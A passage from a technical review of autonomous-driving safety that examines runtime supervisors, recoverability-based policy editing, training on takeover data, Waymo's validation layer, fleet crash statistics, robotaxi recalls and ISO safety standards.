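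In learned traffic, the planners that use rules did worse and the two imitation planners did better. On the hard scenarios, PDM-Hybrid went from seven points ahead of Diffusion Planner to eight points behind. Look notes that the Test14-hard scenarios were selected for being difficult for PDM-Closed. That selection can explain a low score on those scenarios, but not the drop between the two kinds of traffic, because both used the same scenarios.

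Peng and colleagues did not run any learned planner both with and without post-processing, and none of their planners had RL fine-tuning. Their results still cast doubt on the large gain from the refinement module. On Test14-random, Diffusion Planner scores about 89 in replayed traffic, 83 in IDM traffic and 88 in learned traffic. Most of the weakness that the module repaired in the reactive test therefore appears only when the other vehicles follow the IDM. With more realistic vehicles, the module would have less to repair, and its gain might be closer to its gain in replayed traffic. In replayed traffic on Val14, the module helped Diffusion Planner slightly less than it helped Plan-R1, so the apparent interaction could disappear.

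Look tested the 16 hand-written planners with realistic perception in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from recorded drives. The planners received the objects and road layout detected by UniAD instead of exact positions. Nine of them drove better than UniAD's learned planner and seven drove worse. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner, and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31. When another car steered straight at the test car, however, the best hand-written planner did no better than UniAD's. These results suggest that rules can still help when they depend on the model's own perception, although here they replaced the learned planner instead of correcting it.

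## Methods that join training and supervision

Some methods combine safety training and runtime supervision too closely to be classed as either one. One leaves the driving model's weights unchanged, as a supervisor does, but uses reinforcement learning to train a correction that activates only where the model would otherwise fail. Others use takeovers by a supervisor or a human driver as examples for the next round of training. Both approaches can improve driving considerably, but they also fit the driving model and the runtime layer to each other, which makes it harder to argue that the two fail independently.

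### Editing a model only in recoverable states

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, sort the states a car can be in into three groups. The feasible set contains every state from which the original model, driving alone, would never collide or leave the drivable area. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which a corrected version of the model could safely return the car to the feasible set in finite time. In all other states, the car is either already unsafe or has no safe way back to the feasible set.

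In the Simplex architecture, a state is recoverable if the fallback controller can handle it, but here the driving model must be able to handle it, because the aim is to hand the car back to the model in a state where it drives safely. Guan and Li object that existing runtime layers generally check for immediate danger but don't check whether the model can handle the state they leave the car in.

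The edited model's output in state s is

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) · δ(s)

where π(s) is the original model's output, δ(s) is a learned correction and g(s) is a gate equal to 0 or 1. The weights behind π stay frozen. While the gate is closed, the car drives exactly as it did before, so the training cannot make the model forget anything.

In a simple example, recoverability policy editing fails to protect a car in some states where a perfect safety filter would. The car passes an on-ramp and a construction zone at constant forward speed, and can choose only its sideways speed. The original policy steers towards the lane centre when the car is near it and away from it everywhere else, so its feasible set is a region around the centre line. The recoverable set extends outwards from there. The method gives no protection in some states on the on-ramp, where the car could stay safe under a different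 policy but could not get back to the feasible set.

### Learning the sets and the correction

In theory, engineers can find the feasible set by elimination. They start with all states that are safe at present, remove any state from which the model's next action leads outside the set, and repeat until there are no more states to remove. A real car has too many possible states for this, so Guan and Li trained a neural network, F, to estimate the set. They ran the original model in simulation. If a drive had no safety failure, they labelled all its states 1. If a drive had a failure, they labelled every state up to the failure 0.

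A second network, G, estimates recoverability. If a correction brings the car back to the feasible set after T steps without a safety failure, then

G(s) = β^T

and otherwise G(s) is zero. Guan and Li used a discount factor of 0.99 in training, so a return after 10 steps is worth about 0.90 and a return after 50 steps about 0.61.

The recoverable set depends on how good the correction is, but the correction needs to be trained in that same set. Guan and Li therefore alternate between estimating G for the current correction and using reinforcement learning to change the correction so that G rises. They prove that, with exact calculations, this leads to the fastest possible recovery from every recoverable state. During training, the correction is active in all safe states outside the estimated feasible set, so that training can find recoveries that G does not yet predict.

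In use, the gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between the two F thresholds should also keep the gate from opening and closing rapidly, which could cause chattering.

### A car at a red light

One test scenario comes from a real drive in nuPlan that was not in the training data. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s. A vehicle from the side moves towards the main road and then stops to let the car pass, but the car keeps slowing down for the light. After 11.3 seconds the side vehicle sets off again. Under the original model, the car brakes harder and the two vehicles collide at 14.1 seconds.

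With the edited model, the gate opens three times, for 2.1 seconds in total:

- **9.0 to 9.9 seconds.** F has fallen below 0.3, although the side vehicle is still waiting. The correction makes the car speed up.
- **11.4 to 12.3 seconds.** The side vehicle has started to move, and the car speeds up again.
- **12.9 to 13.2 seconds.** The side vehicle accelerates harder, and the correction acts briefly once more.

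The corrections also shift the planned path to the left, away from the side vehicle. The car's speed rises from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, and it gets through without a collision. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two interventions, the car crashed, even though the first came more than two seconds before the side vehicle set off. Without the third, the smallest gap between the vehicles shrank from 53 to 45 centimetres.

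The example shows that a learned correction can succeed where braking fails. However, the side vehicle repeated its recorded movements, whereas a real driver might have waited after seeing the car slow down. Guan and Li's definition of safety also leaves out traffic rules, so a correction that took the car through a red light could still count as a successful recovery.

### Repairs and new failures in 1,708 scenarios

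Guan and Li then tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, including many rare and hazardous ones. The original model collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, they used conventional reinforcement learning to update all the original model's weights.

| Version | Unsafe before and still unsafe | Safe before but now unsafe | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 244 | 0 | 244 |
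| Edited model | 127 | 13 | 140 |
| RL on all weights | 133 | 593 | 726 |

The edited model repaired 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios (48.0%) but failed in 13 of the 1,464 that had been safe. Guan and Li's headline figure of a 48% reduction in safety incidents leaves out these new failures. With them included, the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%. In the scenarios that were already safe, the average scores for comfort, efficiency and rule compliance changed by less than half a point.

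The gate opened in 83% of the unsafe scenarios and in 5.8% of the safe ones, or about 85 safe scenarios. The edited car drives exactly like the original while the gate is closed, so all 13 new failures should be among those 85. If so, about 15% of the scenarios with needless interventions ended in a safety failure.

As with other supervisors, false alarms would matter more for a better model. If the original model failed in only 1% of scenarios, and editing it repaired failures and caused new ones at the same rates as before, then in 10,000 scenarios the edit would repair about 48 failures and cause about 88. Repairs and new failures would be equal if the original model failed in about 1.8% of scenarios. New failures should be rarer in routine traffic than in this test, but Guan and Li do not measure by how much.

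### Why the comparison with reinforcement learning is weak

Reinforcement learning on all weights repaired 45.5% of the unsafe scenarios, almost as many as the edited model did. But only 871 of the 1,464 safe scenarios stayed safe, so the car had three times as many unsafe scenarios as before training. Guan and Li take this as evidence that changing the weights badly damaged the model's existing abilities.

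The result doesn't show that safety training has to cause this much damage, because this baseline was trained only on scenarios in which the original model had failed. It had no practice in ordinary driving to help it keep its existing abilities. The edited model learned from the same scenarios, but its frozen weights and gate protected it from such one-sided data, so the comparison does show an advantage of the gate.

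Developers usually take precautions against forgetting, as Tang and colleagues did with Plan-R1 and Gong and colleagues did with their planner. In *Learning from Mistakes: Post-Training for Driving VLA with Takeover Data*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how the mix of training data affects their method, TakeVLA. The model drove best when about 20% of the training samples came from takeovers and the rest from its original data. Its scores fell as the takeover share rose and were lowest at 100%. A fairer baseline for Guan and Li's method would use a similar mix of new and original data.

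### What the guarantee assumes

Guan and Li prove that the edited car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that the gate uses the exact sets. In traffic, other people's decisions make the next state uncertain, and the networks only estimate the sets.

Because the estimates come from drives of limited length, a state near the end of a drive gets the label 1 even if the model would have crashed a few seconds later. Thirteen of the safe scenarios became unsafe. This could not have happened with exact sets and the assumed dynamics, so the guarantee does not carry over to the networks. The gate also stayed closed in about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, and in another 85 the car failed despite the correction.

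The method also gives little protection against errors in the model's perception. F takes the original model's encoding of the scene as input, and G's training starts from F's weights. If the encoding leaves out a pedestrian, that omission may both make the planned path dangerous and keep the gate closed. A car would still need a supervisor with separate sensors to protect against such errors.

### Takeovers as training examples

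The alternative to a gated correction is to train the model on what happened when something else took control. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) proposed this for the Simplex architecture. The method uses the safety controller's interventions to create new safe demonstrations, choosing those the original policy would have been most likely to produce, so that the policy can become safer without changing more than necessary.

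*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a camera-based driving model in CARLA. A rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, runs alongside the model and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the model's by more than 0.2. The expert receives the true positions of all road users from the simulator, so it can react to things that the model's cameras miss.

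Each round of training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the takeovers, mixed with its original data, as in DAgger. It then trains with a form of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model, with the expert's action as the preferred one and the model's own most likely action as the rejected one. The table shows results on the 220 Bench2Drive routes, which were separate from the training routes.

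| Training | Driving score | Routes finished in time without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover data | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation only, one round | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only, one round | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both, one round | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Both, four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |

According to Liu and colleagues, imitation makes the right action more likely but does little to suppress the wrong one. Preference training suppresses the wrong action, but works better once the model can sometimes produce the right one. The benefit also carried over to a separate benchmark of scenes with hidden hazards, where the average driving score rose from 68.17 to 76.67.

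The expert did not take over during these tests, so the results measure how much the training helped an unsupervised car. The expert finished 83.49% of the routes without a violation, about twice as many as the trained model. The model had learned only part of what its supervisor could do, and the study does not show how often the pair would fail together.

### Takeovers by real drivers

Human takeovers are less reliable examples, because drivers may react late or take over when the model's plan was fine. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google and Waymo suggesting that only about one in five manual takeovers prevented a collision. A model that imitates every takeover can learn to react late or to avoid manoeuvres that were safe. *DRARL* (2025) therefore tries to identify the reason for each takeover and trains only on those the policy caused.

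Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, instead repaired the examples. They used 11,162 takeovers recorded by production vehicles in three Chinese cities. For each moment before a takeover, they generated alternative paths by moving the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier and varying the model's own plans. A neural network then scored the paths. It had learned from normal driving what good paths look like, and from the takeovers to treat the path recorded just before a takeover as probably undesirable.

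If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it became the new training target. This happened for about a third of the moments in the six seconds before a takeover. The researchers kept the recorded path in all other cases and retrained only the parts of the model that plan and select paths.

The test used 587 scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers. A drive succeeded if the model produced valid paths and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb.

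| Training | All scenes | Another vehicle cuts in | Unprotected left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.87% | 86.94% | 42.55% |
| Imitation of the recorded drives | 75.30% | 84.90% | 63.83% |
| Repaired examples | 81.60% | 92.65% | 72.34% |

Imitating the recorded drives helped overall but slightly worsened the results when another vehicle cut in. That drop was only about five scenes, so it could be chance. The gain from repairing the examples was larger, about 37 scenes over plain imitation. Replacing the target whenever any alternative scored higher gave a success rate of 79.36%, compared with 81.39% for replacing it selectively, on nearly the same scenes.

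In this test, the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements and could not react to the model, a weakness common to replayed scenes. The test scenes also came from takeovers, so they contain only situations in which a driver decided to act. A danger that neither the model nor the driver noticed would be missing from both the training and the test.

### A runtime rule with and without takeover training

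The TakeVLA experiment happens to include all four combinations of takeover training and a runtime rule. The rule, called creep, pushes the car forward if it has stood still for a long time. Some of the takeovers in the training data occurred because the car was stuck, so the training and the rule partly address the same failure. These are the driving scores on Bench2Drive:

| Model | Without creep | With creep | Gain from creep |
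|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 79.19 | 84.79 | 5.60 |
| After takeover training | 86.44 | 89.72 | 3.28 |

The interaction between the training and the rule is −2.3 points, which suggests diminishing returns. However, the rule recovered nearly the same share of the points each model was missing, 27% before training and 24% after. The model with both still drove best, so neither the training nor the rule replaced the other. Gao, Liu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs, so the interaction could also be due to chance.

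Creep is designed to keep the car moving, not to prevent crashes, and may add risk. When Liu and colleagues added a similar rule to their model before takeover training, the driving score rose from 56.28 to 61.82, but the infraction score fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The result for creep therefore may not apply to a supervisor that brakes for hazards.

### What happens over repeated rounds

A model that learns from takeovers should need fewer of them, and studies of robot arms have found this. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of fine-tuning. In *RaC* (2025), the number of frames with human intervention also declined as the policy improved.

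The evidence from driving is less clear. Liu and colleagues collected 8,596 takeover samples in the first round, 6,106 in the second, and 5,799, 6,395 and 6,078 in the next three. The number fell by 29% after the first round and then barely changed, while the gains in driving levelled off after the fourth. They attribute the plateau to limits of the original model, which did not recognize whether a traffic light was red or green. More takeovers cannot teach a model to react to something missing from its input. In the TakeVLA experiment, average time-to-collision rose from 7.23 to 8.16 seconds in the first round and then stayed about the same for two more.

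Fewer interventions are also an unreliable sign of a better policy. *Mulligan* (2026), another study of robot manipulation, compared two ways of collecting training data. The share of frames under human control was similar for both and generally fell over the rounds, but the resulting policies had different success rates when tested without human help.

Interventions can fall while the most dangerous gaps remain. In the earlier example, the supervisor detects and prevents 90 of 100 dangerous events per million kilometres. Suppose each round of training on these interventions halves the number of detectable events and leaves the other 10 unchanged.

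| Rounds of training | Interventions | Crashes despite the supervisor | Share of dangerous events detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |

After four rounds, interventions have fallen by 94%, but the supervised car crashes as often as it did at the start. The car would also now have to drive 16 million kilometres to produce as many new training examples as it once did in one million.

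Real training may do better than this, because what a model learns from detectable events can also help it with undetectable ones. Developers can also add recorded crashes to the data, but only after the crashes happen. Near misses that nobody notices are harder to recover. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that human supervisors miss some failures and sometimes intervene needlessly, so takeover records contain both kinds of error.

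Simulation is a partial remedy, because the supervisor that triggers takeovers in training can be better than the one in the car. PDM-Lite has access to true positions, so it can take over in response to hazards that an ordinary camera or lidar would miss. Gong and colleagues needed no supervisor to search for failures in simulation. In later rounds, their training examples came less from the moments before actual failures and more from near misses and disagreements with the human driver.

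### Layers fitted to each other

Recoverability policy editing fits the runtime layer to one version of the model. The feasible set F describes where that version drives safely, and the correction is trained to return the car there. Later safety training changes this set, so the old gate could intervene where the new model would have driven safely, or return control in a state that the new model cannot handle. The developer would have to retrain the gate and the correction as well.

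*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) shows how an outdated shield, a type of safety filter, can fail. The shield relied on assumptions about mass and braking force. When mass and braking force changed but the shield did not, collisions occurred, mainly with weak brakes and high mass. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, but the updated shield intervened more often when braking was weak. Retraining the controller improved performance in some settings and made little difference in others.

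A policy trained behind a safety filter can come to rely on the filter. Training on takeovers shows the model the right action, so it can drive better alone. But this training also makes the supervisor's benefit depend on what the model has learned, because the model learns to avoid the dangers that the supervisor detects. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, even general training reduced the share of crashes that the supervisor prevented. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested their trained models with the source of the takeovers active again, so their experiments do not show whether takeover training has the same effect.

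Even when these methods make the car safer, they therefore weaken the case for multiplying the failure rates of the model and the supervisor. A developer could keep some independent evidence by adding a second supervisor, with its own sensors, whose interventions never enter the training data. Its record would help reveal dangers that the model and the first supervisor both miss. That record would stop being independent evidence once the developer trained the model on those dangers.

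## Deployed vehicles, recalls and safety rules

Companies that run driverless cars on public roads also combine trained models with runtime checks. The largest US fleet has driven enough miles to give a meaningful crash rate in real traffic, but that rate reflects the whole system, including sensors, maps and remote staff. Recalls describe particular failures in more detail, although the filings rarely show whether the model or the runtime checks failed.

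### Waymo's validation layer and Critic

Waymo's driving system uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, and relies on a few large neural networks instead of many small ones with narrow tasks. Srikanth Thirumalai argues in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that if one network turned camera images directly into steering commands, engineers would struggle to understand its decisions. Waymo therefore added a separate onboard validation layer. It checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Thirumalai calls this design "non-negotiable" for running driverless cars safely at scale.

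The validation layer is a runtime supervisor, but unlike the simple kind Sha had in mind, it is itself an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. This may let it recognize dangers that no short rule describes. But engineers can prove much less about such a system, so Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a supervisor that might be perfect hardly applies. Thirumalai calls the layer independent but does not explain whether it has its own sensors and object detector, or whether it learned from the same data as the driving system. How often the layer and the driving system fail together depends on those details. Thirumalai also does not say what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

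Waymo's second check, the Critic, is an AI system that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It does not control the car. It checks safety, compliance with traffic law, and comfort, such as how smoothly the car brakes. Thirumalai warns that without a good critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Engineers use the Critic's results to improve the driving system and focus their own work on the hardest cases.

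Both the Critic and the validation layer check for unsafe paths and breaches of traffic law. If they use the same definitions, training on the Critic's findings may mostly remove paths that the validation layer would have rejected anyway, as with training A in the earlier example. The Critic would add more if it also found bad paths that the validation layer had approved. Waymo has the data to check whether it does, because the Critic reviews drives on which the validation layer was presumably running.

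### Designs at NVIDIA, Aurora and Tesla

NVIDIA supplies computers and software to carmakers. In March 2025 it announced Halos, a safety system that combines hardware, software and design principles with what NVIDIA calls an "advanced algorithmic safety layer". The company favours a single large model that turns sensor data into a path, and recommends adding guardrails and good estimates of uncertainty to generative AI. It is also exploring networks that predict how a scene will develop, so that a car can distinguish anomalies that require fail-safe behaviour from those it can ignore. That would address the many false alarms that monitors for unfamiliar input raise about harmless scenes.

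NVIDIA's introduction to Halos does not specify what the safety layer checks or what takes over when a check fails. Carmakers can also choose individual parts of NVIDIA's system, so two car models that use NVIDIA chips may have quite different supervisors.

Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, puts more emphasis on redundant sensors and on evidence collected before launch. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, the company began commercial driverless trips in May 2025, after more than 3 million miles with safety drivers. It also prepared a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Its lorries combine cameras, lidar and radar into one picture of the scene. This improves perception but does not replace a runtime supervisor, because a system that detects everything around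 it can still plan a dangerous path.

Tesla has dropped radar and does not use lidar, so any check on its cars' planned paths has to rely mainly on cameras, as the driving model does. Glare or darkness could cause both the check and the model to fail.

In two fatal crashes of older Teslas, the driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and the automatic emergency braking both failed to respond to the same hazard. In May 2016, a car on Autopilot drove under a lorry trailer that was crossing its path in Florida. Autopilot did not detect the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and the emergency braking did not engage. A similar crash killed another driver in March 2019. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that Autopilot could not identify the crossing lorry. The emergency braking could not compensate because Tesla had designed it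 for rear-end collisions. The driver was a third safeguard, but had no hands on the wheel for the last eight seconds.

### Crash rates for the complete car

The best outside estimate of Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported.

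According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. That left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which a company's automation was driving. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of the crashes to the police. An airbag deployment was enough for a crash to count, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not.

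Of the crashes that passed, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Smart Cities Dive reports that this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. Because 64 is a small number of crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing only for chance. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

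Waymo's cars were in injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers. They hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is weak evidence that false alarms are uncommon, because a car that often brakes for no reason should get hit from behind more. The cars may still brake needlessly, though, if other features of their driving offset the effect.

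Waymo's own comparison covers more miles. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, including 68.6 million in Phoenix and 53.5 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with an average human crash rate in the areas where it operates. The company puts its reduction in serious-injury crashes at 94%, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). This does not contradict the 68% from IIHS, because the two figures cover crashes of different severity. Serious crashes are also much rarer, so an estimate for them needs many more miles to be equally precise.

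Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Even with that data, comparing companies would not show how much a supervisor helps, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps, training and choice of roads.

### Why fleet data cannot divide the credit

A fleet's crash rate measures S(1,1), the result with both safety training and a supervisor. The human crash rate is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't show how the same car would perform without one of its layers. If Waymo's driving system crashed 12.8 times per million miles without the validation layer, the layer would be preventing 90% of crashes. If the system crashed only 1.6 times, the layer would be preventing 20%. In both cases the car would crash 1.28 times per million miles with the layer, so nobody outside the company could tell which case was true.

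No company is known to publish results with one layer switched off. Testing this way on public roads would be dangerous, but a company could do it in simulation. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, enough to compare four versions of its system. The results would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacts to each version.

Intervention rates would be easier to publish and would help a little. Waymo's description of its validation layer does not include how often the layer rejects a path. The closest public figures have come from the disengagement reports that California collected from companies testing with a safety driver. These reports count the times the driver took over or the system handed back control, not the times an onboard supervisor corrected the driving model.

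A company could not tell from an intervention rate how many crashes a supervisor prevented, because some interventions are needless, as many were in the Argus experiment. It could estimate the driving system's crash rate without the supervisor by simulating what would have happened after each rejected path. To learn what safety training adds, it would also have to run an earlier version of the driving model that lacked the training behind the same supervisor.

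### Recalls as case studies

When a US company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driverless cars, a recall often means a software update to a fleet that the company owns. Waymo has filed five recall reports that concern driving decisions.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
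| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then drove on too early | Software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software, better handling of planned closures and more remote assistance |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
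| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove on while a police officer's stop signal still applied | Software |

The filings do not mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether the layer approved the dangerous paths, had no rule for them, or was running in the same form at the time. We can still ask what a supervisor would have needed to catch each failure.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on before the signals ended. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a conflict between stopping for the bus and Waymo's design goal of not holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A waiting car's software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and move it to clear the road.

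That feature had been there for some time without causing this problem. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions caused some cars to classify themselves as blocking the bus. Cases like this, where an update to one part creates a new kind of failure elsewhere, support Terrosi and colleagues' advice to retest the model and supervisor together after every change.

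A supervisor could have caught these failures with a rule to stay still while the stop arm is out. In many cases the car had already recognized the bus, since it had stopped. But a collision check would probably not have stopped the car from moving again if nobody was in its path. Waymo told the regulator that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses.

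The remedy changed the priorities so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo filed it as a software remedy and did not specify whether engineers had retrained a model, written a new rule or both. It installed the update in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025.

The violations continued. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils, then asked a human remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The remote assistant's error shows that an additional check can make a car less safe if the check can overrule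 a correct decision to stop.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had been adequate. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The investigation may show how many of the later violations came from the original fault and how many from other causes, such as remote assistance.

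### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going.

A supervisor with access to that detection could have ordered a stop. Deciding when to stop is difficult because most wet patches are harmless, and a stopped car on a fast road may get hit from behind. To be useful, the supervisor would need a good estimate of the water's depth and a fallback that could find a safe place to stop or turn round. A time-to-collision check would have nothing to measure if there were no other road user for the car to hit.

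Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These limits are separate from safety training and runtime supervision, and they reduce how often the cars meet situations that both handle badly. They are quick to introduce but depend on someone predicting where the danger will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

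### Construction zones and closed lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo did not specify which cause applied to each incident.

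If the cameras and detector missed the zone, a supervisor that relied on them would have missed it too, so it would have needed its own detector or a list of planned closures from the road authorities. If the car recognized the zone but entered it to avoid something else, a rule against closed lanes could have stopped it, though an absolute rule could also block the only way to avoid a crash.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. Its software update improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned zones and allowed remote staff to help more. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

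*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 6 November, Waymo had limited where its cars could drive so that they would avoid such lanes, but the last three incidents still happened, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury.

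On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The agency also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service across the US.

The problem's return shows that a remedy with several parts, including software, operations and remote assistance, left gaps that none of the parts covered. The June update may still have helped, since Waymo may have been driving more freeway miles by the autumn and the filings do not include a rate per mile.

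### A police officer's hand signal

The other November recall followed a collision in May 2026. A Waymo car obeyed a hand signal to stop from a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, the software had not kept the officer's command in force while the officer was out of sight.

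Thirumalai expects vision-language models to improve hand-signal recognition, among other abilities. In this case the system recognized the signal but did not retain it. A supervisor that checked only the current scene would have had no basis for intervening, because it would have detected neither the officer nor the other vehicle. It would have needed a rule that kept the stop command active over time, as the scene-graph monitors described earlier can do for stop signs. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

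### Failures that leave no trace in crash rates

Most of these failures involved a traffic rule or an unusual scene, not an imminent collision. A supervisor that checks only distances and speeds would have missed many of them. Crash statistics also omit most of them. Streetsblog USA points out that the IIHS figures do not cover passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance. A fleet can therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children or road workers.

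The recalls also give a biased picture of the two layers. A path that the validation layer rejected would not normally lead to a recall, so the filings contain only failures that got past every check. They can show kinds of danger that both layers miss, but not how many dangers either layer removes.

Other companies' vehicles have had similar gaps. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they did not identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency scene. To prevent this, a runtime supervisor would have needed to recognize smoke on its own or respond cautiously to an unfamiliar scene.

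### When stopping causes harm

The clearest case of a dangerous fallback involved Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was trapped underneath. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a road, but here it depended on the same perception system that had just failed.

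Needless braking also injures people. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation that found dozens of injuries, including whiplash and sprains, among people testing Waymo and Zoox cars in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. It is unclear from the reports whether the driving models or separate supervisors applied the brakes.

A stop that is safe for one car can also be harmful when a whole fleet stops at once. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. Tests of a single supervised car would not reveal this danger, which arises when a shared fault triggers the same fallback in every vehicle.

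### What industry standards ask for

None of the four industry standards that matter most for driverless cars requires a separate supervisor. They call for developers to show that the whole system is safe enough, and they allow a runtime check as one of several ways to achieve that.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It gives each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers may split a requirement between two components, so that a simple checker meets level D while the more complex component needs no safety level of its own. This gives companies a strong reason to add a supervisor, because meeting level D with a large neural network would be very hard. Developers then have to show that the two components are sufficiently independent, which is a problem if they share cameras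 or detectors.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A network that fails to recognize an overturned lorry may be working exactly as its developers built it. Developers following the standard search for such situations, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can improve the model, add a check or restrict where the car drives. Waymo's flood remedy was such a restriction.

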